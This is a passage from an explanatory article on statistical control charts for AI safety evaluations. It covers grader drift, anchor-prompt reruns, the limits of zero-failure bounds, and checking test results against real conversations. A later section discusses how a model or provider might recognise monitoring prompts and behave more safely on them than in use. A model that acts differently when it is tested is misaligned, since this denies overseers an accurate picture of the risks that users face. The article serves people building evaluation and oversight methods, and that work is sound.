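Regrading old responses comes early because a stricter grader would also raise the unsafe count on the rerun anchors. It works best when each response's new label is compared with its old one. Suppose the grader had marked 13 of 240 old responses unsafe and now marks 25, with all twelve changes going from safe to unsafe. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all twelve would go that way once in 4,096 times. Comparing the totals as separate samples would show a difference of only two standard errors.

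*Who Drifted* makes this check continuous. The current grader re-scores a fixed set of human-labeled responses at regular intervals, and a second chart tracks its disagreement with the human labels. Because the responses and labels never change, a lasting rise in disagreement must come from the grader.

Detecting a change with the anchor prompts takes several runs. In the invented series, the 24 anchor prompts should produce about 1.9 unsafe responses per run, or 3.3 if the odds of an unsafe response had doubled. Over ten runs, the expected totals would be about 19 and 33, which differ by more than three standard deviations.

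| Old responses, regraded | Anchor prompts, rerun | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More marked unsafe | More unsafe | The grader has changed, and possibly the model too |
| Same as before | More unsafe | The model, its system prompt or the servers have changed |
| Same as before | Same as before | The new prompts are harder, the alarm was chance, or the change affects only requests unlike the anchors |

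The invented series belongs in the last row, and the prompt records would reveal the change of mix.

Some results shouldn't wait for these checks. If a response contains usable instructions for a serious attack, the developer should act on that response whatever the chart shows. For less urgent cases, Xie's list of possible reactions includes an audit, human review, a fallback system and suspension of a particular feature.

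Recording the cause of every alarm, including false ones, is also worthwhile. After a year or two, the log would show how often the chart gives false alarms on real safety batches, a rate nobody seems to have published.

### What no chart can show

A chart can be stable while the rate is unacceptable. Factories set specification limits, which are based on what the product must do, separately from control limits, which are based on how the process has behaved. A safety team likewise needs to decide what rate it will accept and compare the model's rate with that figure directly.

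An evaluation that finds no unsafe responses can't rule out many failures in use. If none of 400 independent responses is unsafe, the 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/400), or about 0.75%. At that rate, a service that receives a million similar requests a day would give about 7,500 unsafe responses.

The bound also applies only to requests like those in the batch, so the chart cannot show how the model responds to an attack that none of the prompts use. It covers only the version of the product tested. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, xAI's model, ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. Testing the model directly, without the system prompt used on X, would have missed all three.

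The hardest case is a system that behaves differently when tested. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could recognise monitoring requests and keep its answers to them constant, though they think inconsistencies elsewhere would risk exposing this. They report no case of it. A model that was more careful with prompts that looked like tests would affect a chart in the same way, without any deception by the provider. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only measure the tested behaviour more precisely. Anchor prompts are probably the easiest to recognise, since their wording is the same every week.

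The most direct check is to grade a random sample of real conversations with the same grader and see whether the unsafe rate on similar requests matches the rate in the batches. Usually only the developer can do this, and privacy rules may restrict it. During the 2025 incidents, Anthropic's privacy controls limited which user conversations its engineers could examine, so a developer who wants this comparison should arrange for it before an alarm occurs.
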